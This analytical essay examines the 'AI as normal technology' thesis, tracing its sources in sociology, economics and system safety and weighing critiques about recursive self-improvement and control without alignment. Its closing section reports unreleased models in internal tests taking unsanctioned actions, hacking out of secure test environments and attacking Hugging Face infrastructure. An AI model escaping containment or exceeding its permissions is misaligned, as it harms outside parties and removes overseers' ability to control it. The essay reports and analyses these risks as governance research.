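Some people doubt AI hype because they think the technology will soon stop improving. This view became popular in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. Max Read, in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, described users who were bored or annoyed by the model, and quoted one on Reddit who now worried less about superintelligence. Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, argued that building bigger models no longer brought large gains, so companies were tuning the models they already had. He compared the early stage of training a model to building a car and the later stage to tuning it.

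Narayanan and Kapoor found it "strange" that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5's release. They had predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities continued to advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They counted GPT-5 as a success because OpenAI had concentrated on making it easier to use. They also reject the label "AI skeptics", since the second sentence of their essay compares AI to electricity.

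The two kinds of doubt lead to different predictions. If Newport were right and models stopped improving, Narayanan would still expect large effects. He said in his keynote that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades as people connect them to other systems, supply the unwritten knowledge of each profession and change the rules that prevent their use. He expects much of this work to take decades even if models keep improving quickly.

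Recent progress has counted against predictions that AI capabilities would plateau. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has an impact.

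Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about GPT-5 is sensible for any single release, but too strong for a long series of them. They partly accept this. In the guide, they describe plans to detect when AI agents are capable enough to transform a field, and say that reaching this level would test their claims about other barriers more severely. Insufficient ability could then no longer explain slow effects, leaving only the other barriers as an explanation.

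In his keynote, Narayanan argued that AI's ability had already grown faster than its usefulness. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The reliability measures included whether an agent gives consistent results, handles small changes, detects its own failures and avoids irreversible damage.

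Most benchmarks would give the same score to two agents that each complete 70 per cent of a company's tasks correctly, even if only one is consistent. If an agent always succeeds at the same kinds of task, the company can hand those over and keep the rest. But if it fails unpredictably three times in ten, someone has to check everything it does.

Narayanan and his colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The recent mathematical results fit this account, because a computer can check a proof. But the results also weaken Narayanan's claim in July that AI was nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, since finding a proof can require such connections.

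The evidence on reliability supports the forecast that AI's effects will be slow, but it also suggests that the forecast depends more on the technology than Narayanan implies. He says the next model release will not remove the barriers to using AI, yet he also says that reliability is the concern people mention most. Reliability is partly a property of the models, and he hopes it will keep improving. If AI companies solve the reliability problem, many organisations will lose their best reason to delay using AI.

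## Where do the view's ideas about institutions, control and resilience come from?

The histories of electricity and hybrid corn support only the view's economic argument, which a reader can accept without accepting its safety argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan base the safety argument on the claim that people can control AI without aligning it, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Both arguments assume that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

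The safety argument and the policies that go with it draw on their own sources in sociology, economic history, law and engineering. The notes to the 2025 essay cite only some of these sources.

### Determinism and its critics

Kapoor and Narayanan reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will determine its own future. Sociologists have made a similar case since the 1980s. In a 1984 paper, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker illustrated it with the history of the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and risky, while many women and older men thought it too dangerous to ride. John Dunlop's air-filled tyres of 1888 reduced vibration, but racers didn't consider vibration a problem and accepted the tyres only after seeing them win races. Pinch and Bijker concluded that engineering alone could not explain why the modern bicycle became standard,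 because people first had to agree on what a bicycle was for.

Similarly, according to the guide, most observers did not expect AI companions to become so common, or foresee the harm from chatbots that some people now call "AI psychosis". Many had expected AI to manipulate elections, but this had not happened by September 2025.

The essay's notes don't cite Pinch and Bijker or Langdon Winner, another well-known writer on the politics of technology, so both connections are only resemblances. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner described a tomato-harvesting machine developed by University of California researchers. Only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The researchers could have worked on something that helped small farms. But Winner also thought some technologies leave less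 choice, which limits the argument. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command whatever kind of society has it.

If Winner is right, how much choice people have over advanced AI depends partly on the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan think nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents. A country that regulates nuclear power badly suffers most of the harm itself, so it has a reason to regulate well. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where the comparison with the atomic bomb would be most relevant.

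Rejecting determinism also makes it harder to be confident that change will be slow. The guide accepts that human and political choices could lead to radically different futures, even the one in *AI 2027*.

### Who gains from new machines

The expectation that AI will cause familiar harms has a clearer source in *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the book twice, including in a passage on the exploitation and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. It counts as cited evidence under the grades used earlier.

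Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. Suppose a workshop has ten workers who make 100 chairs a day, and a new machine lets four workers make 120. Output per worker triples, from 10 to 30. But if a fifth worker would add almost nothing, the owner has no reason to hire one or to pay the other four more. Wages are more likely to rise if a technology creates new tasks that make extra workers valuable, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. In Britain, wages rose little during the first decades of factory production. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later wage increases to new kinds of work, such as on the railways, and to trade unions and wider voting rights.

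Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expect people and organisations to use AI for their own advantage and so worsen existing problems, such as job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They think that if AI is a normal technology, such risks are far more important than catastrophic ones. They suggest stronger social safety nets and taxes on AI companies to help fund journalism and the arts.

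Acemoglu and Johnson's book gives less support to the view's emphasis on deployment. They want researchers to develop more technology that makes workers useful and less that replaces or monitors them. If AI companies mostly develop systems that replace people, employers and governments will have fewer good options when they decide how to use AI.

### Anticipation and resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan took their idea of resilience from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, whose *Resilience* (2017) described four ways to govern a new technology and gave an example of where each should be the main approach.

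| Approach | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis: estimate the danger and reduce it to an acceptable level | Before harm | A new chemical |
| Precaution: restrict the technology until someone shows that it is safe | Before harm | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability: make those responsible pay | After harm | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience: limit the damage and recover | After harm, with preparation beforehand | AI |

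Kapoor and Narayanan openly draw on this scheme. They reproduce it, quote its definition of resilience and agree that the two approaches that act before harm occurs suit AI poorly. Marchant and Stevens in turn credit the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who does not appear in the essay's notes, so his influence on the essay is indirect.

Wildavsky, in *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, defined anticipation as trying to avoid dangers that people only suspect, and resilience as coping with unexpected dangers once they appear. Banning a drug is anticipation, while a drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience. He thought anticipation was the better strategy only if people knew what would go wrong, when, how and how badly, and then acted on that knowledge.

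In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, he added the economic argument that taking risks makes societies richer and richer societies are safer, so forbidding a risky technology can lead to more deaths in the long run. The economist Martin Katzman, reviewing the book, agreed that richer societies were safer on average but doubted that more wealth still made rich places safer. People in Utah, for example, lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada.

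Wildavsky recognised that a society can learn from a disaster only if it survives it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Marchant and Stevens also say the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. They assigned AI to resilience in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, because they considered the risks from superintelligence "diffuse and distant". Someone who now thinks those risks are close could use the same scheme to assign AI to precaution, alongside the flu virus.

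Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and more measurements gave the answer. Classing a risk as speculative helps in choosing research, but not in deciding what to do in the meantime. If the measurements had taken five years, a 2 per cent chance would have been a good reason to start preparing to deflect the asteroid.

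Many of the policies that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and a duty to report incidents, would help whether or not their view of AI is right. But they also favour policies that could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as promoting competition by releasing open models. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because a company can't take one back after people have downloaded it. Wildavsky's own reasoning supports anticipation for irreversible steps such as releasing an open model.

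Resilience also costs money before anything goes wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* defends resilience against a critic who accepts the economic part of the view but wants restrictions on what AI companies can release. The essay acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. If that continues, the strategy will offer much less protection than promised.

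### Can people control complex systems?

Kapoor and Narayanan openly draw on system safety for their ideas about control. They propose fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set limit. They also borrow cybersecurity's principle of least privilege, under which people and programs get access only to what they need.

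The view's source for system safety is Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. The notes don't cite Leveson directly. Her main point is that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it, so reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision and a bad safety culture, which replacing the driver would not have fixed.

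In Leveson's account, the controller of a process, whether human or machine, needs four things: a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, information about what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. For example, an AI agent that pays a company's bills needs the goal of paying only genuine invoices, the power to stop a payment, information about whether the goods arrived, and an accurate model of how suppliers normally charge. If a supplier changes its bank and the agent doesn't receive this information, it may block a genuine payment or approve a fake one, even if all its software works as designed.

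Kapoor and Narayanan reason similarly about misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They therefore want most defences to be outside the model, in email filters, web browsers and staff training. People have already spent decades using these defences against human attackers, but the defences give much less protection against a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

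Dobbe is less confident than Kapoor and Narayanan. He writes that it would be "naive" to think engineers can simply apply these methods to AI, because AI systems are so flexible that it is hard to specify what they must never do. He calls large language models "unsafe by design" and suggests system safety may be most useful for deciding when not to use AI.

He also reports a finding by Jens Rasmussen, another pioneer of system safety, that organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to let their safeguards weaken. Even in aviation, an industry known for its safety culture, Boeing hurried to put new engines on its 737 and bypassed checks on how they would affect the autopilot, and two of the planes crashed. Rasmussen's finding conflicts with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that market forces will be the main reason companies keep AI under control. They argue that poorly controlled AI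 makes too many mistakes to be good business.

The essay's main evidence that markets reward safety comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was the most careful of the leading companies and became the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that social media turned out differently, because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. The market is therefore most likely to reward safety when accidents are easy to see and trace. An AI system that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people would be more like social media.

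The sociologist Charles Perrow was even more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he described two properties that make a system dangerous. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a badly run department rarely brings down the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

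Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply Perrow's ideas to AI. They describe his finding that such systems will almost inevitably have a major accident if they run for long enough. Even a small risk adds up. If each of 100 plants independently has a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

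Perrow also thought that safety devices could cause accidents by making a system more complex, which is a problem for anyone who plans to control AI by adding layers of monitoring. Leveson thinks his conclusions are too pessimistic, because engineers can often design a system with simpler interactions and looser links. Kapoor and Narayanan don't cite or answer Perrow themselves, though they cite Marchant and Stevens, who mention him.

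Perrow's theory supports some of their advice. They warn that if many applications rely on one model, a single flaw could affect all of them, and that letting AI do larger tasks from start to finish makes it harder to supervise. But they expect these dangers to act as a "natural check" on how much control people give up. Perrow would have expected people to accept the dangers for the sake of speed and profit, at least until a serious accident.

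### AI compared with markets and bureaucracies

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also see AI as continuous with the past, but they draw on different sources. *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, starts from Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer with the optimistic timetables, who also studied how organisations make decisions. Simon thought that people can't process enough information to find the best choice, so they "satisfice", or settle for one that is good enough. They also rely on institutions to simplify the world. A baker can respond to the price of flour without studying the wheat harvest, and an official can use census categories to plan schools for people they will never meet.

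Farrell and Shalizi call such simplifications "coarse-grainings". A language model is also a coarse-graining, since it compresses an enormous body of text into statistical patterns that people can use. They therefore compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which they call social technologies because these institutions reorganise relations between people.

Every simplification leaves something out, and this can favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners could then mix just enough good grain into a poorer batch to reach a higher grade, and sell it for more. Farmers felt cheated, but they had trouble explaining how such a technical system worked against them. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over AI, because even experts often can't tell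 what information a model has discarded.

They think researchers who study general-purpose technologies have given too little attention to the new institutions that made the Industrial Revolution possible. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, had already criticised the normal-technology view more directly. He wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. He also thinks powerful technologies spread slowly because people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit.

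The first criticism is slightly unfair, given the essay's long list of possible harms, but the list doesn't explain how AI would cause them. The second is more important. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly attribute delay to learning, reorganisation and slow institutions. If a hospital is slow to adopt AI because its nurses are resisting job cuts, more training won't solve the problem, and the delay could end suddenly if the managers win.

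Political leaders can also act on what they expect from AI before it is ready. Shortly after Donald Trump's second election victory, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to the Department of Government Efficiency whether firing many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and make most of the jobs unnecessary. The department went on to make large cuts to the US government. A forecast of slow diffusion doesn't cover this effect, because a government can dismiss its experts long before AI can replace them.

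Farrell and Shalizi's approach raises more specific questions about control. China's central government has used economic statistics to judge provincial officials, who have manipulated the figures in response. If the government switched to AI-written reports, the officials could try to influence the documents the AI uses. Fail-safes and circuit breakers would not prevent this, because the AI would be working normally.

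They avoid strong predictions, but their claim that statistical models handle genuinely new situations badly is too broad, because AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their point is stronger for government, where a computer can't check decisions the way it can check a proof. For example, it can't check whether an agency has struck the right balance between helping the unemployed quickly and stimulating the economy, because people disagree about which matters more.

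The two pairs are closer to allies than opponents. Farrell and Shalizi mainly criticise predictions about artificial general intelligence, and they cite Narayanan to support their account of bureaucracy. Kapoor and Narayanan thank Farrell as a participant in a workshop on AI and democratic freedoms, but they don't cite Simon or the idea of a social technology in their notes, so this is a resemblance rather than a documented influence. The pairs are further apart on control. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively expect bureaucracies that use language models to be harder to control than either their supporters hope or their critics fear.

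## Which assumptions did the 2025 essay inherit, and do they hold for AI?

The forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on four assumptions from older work. The first is that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet. The second is that people and organisations set the pace of change. The third is that the main limits on AI lie outside the technology, so better AI can't remove them. The fourth is that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Most of the evidence for these assumptions comes from machines that could not do research, run a business or take actions nobody had asked for.

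The most detailed criticism is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply by Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They expected AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. They thought the resulting systems would be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

### Is AI in the same class as electricity?

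The first assumption comes from the economists who developed the idea of a general-purpose technology. They showed that steam, electricity and computing did little for the economy until their users had made many inventions of their own. Building on this, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI products and their users to take several decades to adjust to each other, because that is how long it took with electricity, computers and the internet.

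The obvious objection to comparing AI with electricity is that electricity could not invent anything. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces this line of thought to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine, which could then design another that was better again.

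The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what automated research could mean for growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Their models also keep track of the machines that do the research, but a simplified version needs only one equation:

yearly increase in *A* = *R* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research, and *φ* measures how much past discoveries help (positive) or hinder (negative) new ones. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *R* × *A*^(*φ* − 1). With a fixed number of human researchers, *R* stays the same, so growth slows unless *φ* is at least 1.

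Now suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the level of technology doubles how much research AI can do. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^*φ*. Growth speeds up whenever *φ* is above zero, which is a much easier condition to meet. The table shows how long each doubling of *A* would take if the first took 12 months.

| *φ* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
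|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

In the first row, the doublings become so quick that *A* reaches infinity after about 41 months. That is impossible, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop it. Of the possible limits that Aghion and his co-authors discuss, the most important is that growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good people become at everything else. If experiments that AI can't speed up take a fifth of research time, research can never go more than five times as fast as before. *R* then stops rising with *A*, and growth slows as it does with human researchers.

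Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similarly conditional conclusion in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). A country can use extra output to build more machines but not to make more workers, which limits its growth. If AI could replace workers in most jobs, extra output could expand the workforce too. Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether this could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to roughly 30 per cent a year. At that rate the economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent. They examined nine counterarguments and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They called such growth plausible but thought high confidence was unjustified, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production.

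In these models, the pattern of earlier technologies depends on people remaining essential to research and production. That was never in doubt for the dynamo, but it is uncertain for AI, so the models leave open whether AI will break the pattern.

There is some evidence that AI already speeds up its own development. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems. Anthropic also commissioned a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". On those figures, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplied the speed of progress by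 about 1.7.

That is a large effect, but a loop needs more than a single increase in speed. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* lists three conditions: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each new model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not build up. It predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. METR's figure covers one year at one company, so it can't show whether the improvements are getting bigger.

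Narayanan gave a related warning in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing. He wrote that people were conflating delegating tasks to AI, fully automating those tasks, automating the whole process, and making faster progress. A company can do each of these without doing the next.

He also described a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thought AI could make this worse because researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas. That worry is reasonable for open-ended research, but the paradox looks weaker in mathematics. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed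 to prove for more than 150 years.

Computers sped up research too, so faster research alone doesn't set AI apart. AI would differ in kind from earlier technologies only if it could do every essential step of research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says it is wrong to think that a model like GPT-6 could already do all office work, because today's models lack basic learning abilities. Someone can therefore agree with Narayanan about the present and still expect the comparison with electricity to fail within a few years.

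### Can AI do the adapting?

David's study of factories, early diffusion studies of farmers and Ding's work on engineers all support the second assumption, that a technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan call this limit inherent. These histories don't show that it is, because in all of them people had to do the adapting.

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also think that Kapoor and Narayanan look at the most cautious organisations, such as hospitals that buy a sepsis model only after long deliberation, when the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Their example of an aggressive user is the social network X, which in 2025 released what they describe as an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X briefly withdrew it, then brought it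 back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

They add that professionals often adopt AI without waiting for their employers. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and Alexander, a doctor himself, thought this sounded right. Another found that use of AI among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The figure for doctors is hard to reconcile with the medical association survey that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, which found far fewer doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion. The surveys must have used different questions or reached different doctors, so neither is a safe basis for a claim about medicine as a whole.

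In Alexander's account, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can start using them at once. If a loop of self-improvement begins there, it makes little difference that a hospital takes ten years to change its procedures. This objection concerns a few very unusual organisations, so histories of the average factory or farm can't be used to answer it. Kapoor and Narayanan also exclude military AI from their analysis, so they have no answer to his point about armed forces.

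A different objection applies to ordinary companies. People had to work out how to rearrange each factory around electric motors, but an AI system might be able to study a company's procedures, redesign them, write the new software and train the staff. The main reply is that much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They point out that anyone who has outsourced a software project knows how much effort it takes to specify exactly what they want.

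In his September note, Narayanan goes further and expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to define as a task. He thinks people will keep the work between these tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise, so they will remain a bottleneck even if AI can do all the defined tasks in most office jobs.

This may be right, but it is partly a prediction about AI's abilities. New employees also arrive without a company's unwritten knowledge, and they pick it up by watching, asking and making mistakes. An AI system that could learn on the job this way would need much less help from the people around it. The second assumption therefore depends on current models being weak at this kind of learning, as well as on the habits of organisations.

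Slow organisations might also not have to adapt, if new companies run largely by AI replaced them. Suppose such companies start with 1 per cent of a market. If their sales double every year relative to the older companies' sales, they will have about 39 per cent after six years and 56 per cent after seven. If their relative sales grow by 25 per cent a year, they will take about 21 years to reach half. Replacement can therefore be much faster than reform, but only if the newcomers have a very large advantage.

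Fast firms also replaced some slow ones during electrification, since unit drive went mostly into new plants, so the long delays in that history already include the effect of this replacement. However, a company whose managers and staff could be copied in an afternoon would be new.

The software industry provides an early test. According to Narayanan, many people expected in 2025 that once AI could write nearly all code, output would explode, software engineers would become obsolete, and customers would write their own programs and drop their suppliers. Many companies have since reached that point, but their output has not exploded and they still need engineers. This is evidence against the versions of the objection that predict the fastest change, since AI-run firms should find it easiest to compete in software. But the evidence covers only about a year, during which AI agents still needed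 a lot of supervision.

Competition could also weaken human control. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, the person often approves them without real scrutiny, or the company loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer lighter oversight, such as audits and monitoring, and want regulation to make companies keep people in control. Whether people keep setting the pace then depends partly on law. A new firm can't treat patients without a licence or open a rival court, so the assumption that they will is safest in medicine, law and government, and weakest in software and AI research.

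### Do the limits lie outside the technology?

An earlier version of Kapoor and Narayanan's third assumption appears in *Why Transformative Artificial Intelligence Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve* (2023), by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang. They noted that trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy had never exceeded 3 per cent a year, despite steam, electricity and computers. They thought the hardest problems for AI would limit its economic effect, and that social and economic obstacles would remain even if the technology kept improving.

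Part of the 2025 essay's reasoning goes back to the economist William Baumol. Imagine an economy in which 50 people make goods and 50 provide care. Each produces one unit a year, and customers want equal amounts of both. If AI makes goods workers ten times as productive, about 9 people can make all the goods, and the other 91 can provide care. The economy then produces about 91 units of each instead of 50, so a tenfold improvement in half the economy has raised output by only 82 per cent. Even if goods needed no workers, output could only double. Any further growth would have to come from care, where AI has not yet helped.

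Kapoor and Narayanan add laws and institutions to this list of slow parts. Their clearest example is air traffic control. AI could probably write a modern control system quickly, but people would still have to pay for it, prove it was safe, retrain the controllers and switch to it without closing the airspace. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they give a general reason to expect such obstacles. Earlier waves of technology have already sped up the parts of most jobs that were easy to speed up, so whatever still holds the work back is likely to be something technology can't easily change, such as a regulation. They also think productivity gains in law and scientific research can intensify competition in which everyone does more work and society gains little.

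The claim that better AI can't remove these limits covers several kinds of obstacle, and they would not all respond in the same way.

| Obstacle | Example | What better AI could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs many examples to learn from | Self-driving cars needed two decades of development | Remove much of it, by learning as quickly as people do |
| Results take time to appear | A trial must run for five years to measure five-year survival | Reduce it, by choosing better drugs to test or simulating some tests |
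| Somebody has to give permission | A regulator must approve a new air traffic control system | Prepare the evidence faster, but not make the decision |
| People disagree | Nurses resist job cuts | Very little, unless it can change their minds |

The dispute over self-driving cars belongs in the first row. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discussed two ways the outside world slows development. Developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failure, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Alexander and his colleagues reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some can manage after ten or twenty hours. They argue that if a car takes twenty years to learn the same skill, the main problem is that the technology learns inefficiently. They see no reason why AI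 should always need more examples than a person does.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks for strong evidence against its thesis. One argument it considers is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating. The concession that progress would be slower helps Kapoor and Narayanan, whose forecast is also about speed, but it also suggests that missing data is a temporary obstacle.

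Kapoor and Narayanan have a better case where learning requires experiments on people. They give drug testing and economic policy as examples, and write that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers run such experiments on a large scale. Alexander's group thinks AI could learn a good deal about society from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT every day. Those conversations might help AI predict what people say and want, but they would not show whether a new drug damages the liver after three years.

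Alexander and his colleagues expect the last two rows of the table to stop holding as well. They write that AI companies with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. They add that governments already rely on AI, citing a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used it daily or several times a week. Kapoor and Narayanan might answer with their prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. But that would not help their case much, because an official may have good reasons to approve a new system quickly, and ordinary lobbying by rich AI companies might be enough to persuade the official.

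*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the bottlenecks "structural, not incidental" and argues that people overestimate how far companies could get around them by using capable models internally. The argument is convincing for hospitals, power grids and other settings where work must happen in the physical world or with the public's consent. It is less convincing for a company's own research, where the bottlenecks are mainly computing power, staff and money.

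Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the 2025 essay, no longer treat external limits as fixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and Bommasani use medicine as an example. Some people say that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials take years. The three agree with this answer but treat it as a "starting point". They ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation, and how regulators could work differently. If such reforms succeed, the limits that support the forecast of decades will shrink, partly because of AI.

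Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote in the guide that many of the limits to AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems. The words in brackets turn part of the assumption into a recommendation. A law that requires a human signature is outside the AI system, but a parliament can repeal it in a week. The third assumption is true of many limits today, but how long it stays true depends on which limits governments keep.

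### Can a model be dangerous before anyone releases it?

The fourth assumption began as a claim about benefits. Schumpeter and Ding both attributed them to the use of an invention rather than the invention itself. Kapoor and Narayanan extend this claim to risks, writing that both come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's effects.

The 2025 essay supports the extension with an account of how organisations come to trust a machine. An AI system has to work reliably on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and redesign it. A system that takes orders too literally would therefore fail long before it could do much harm.

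This account fits a product that a customer buys and tries out, but a laboratory can use its own model without those steps. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used it heavily for coding, producing data and work as an agent, and had no plans to release it.

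Models under test have also caused harm outside the laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported that models in internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. A researcher it quoted said that models from several developers had, without being asked, hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies.

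More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Anonymous insiders may be more worried than their colleagues, and the companies have not published enough for outsiders to check each claim. But an Anthropic spokesperson accepted the main point, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

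Defenders of the fourth assumption can reply that internal use is a form of deployment. The model in the Hugging Face attack could do damage only because it reached the internet, so better barriers around the test might have prevented the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan borrow a cybersecurity principle, least privilege, that calls for such barriers. They also foresaw that a model might "escape" and copy itself, and discussed this as a form of misalignment.

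The reply preserves the assumption's wording but removes much of its value. Kapoor and Narayanan find deployment reassuring because it gives customers, regulators, insurers and courts many chances to intervene. When the only user is the company that made the model, nearly all of them disappear. There may be no customer to complain, and a regulator may not know the model exists. Kapoor and Narayanan think regulators should concentrate on how people use AI, but make an exception for transparency rules. Requiring companies to report on internal use would fit that exception, and the events of 2026 make such a requirement more urgent.

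The incidents also bear on the 2025 essay's claim that people can control AI without aligning it. Alexander and his colleagues accept that such controls are useful while AI is close to human level, because they gain time, but doubt that they would work against something much more capable. They write that ordinary cybersecurity works because people know which of their own programs they can trust and because most attackers will spend only limited effort on one target. An intelligence agency can't rely on either, so it also has to make sure its own staff are not working for the enemy. Similarly, they think the makers of very capable AI will need alignment as well as controls.

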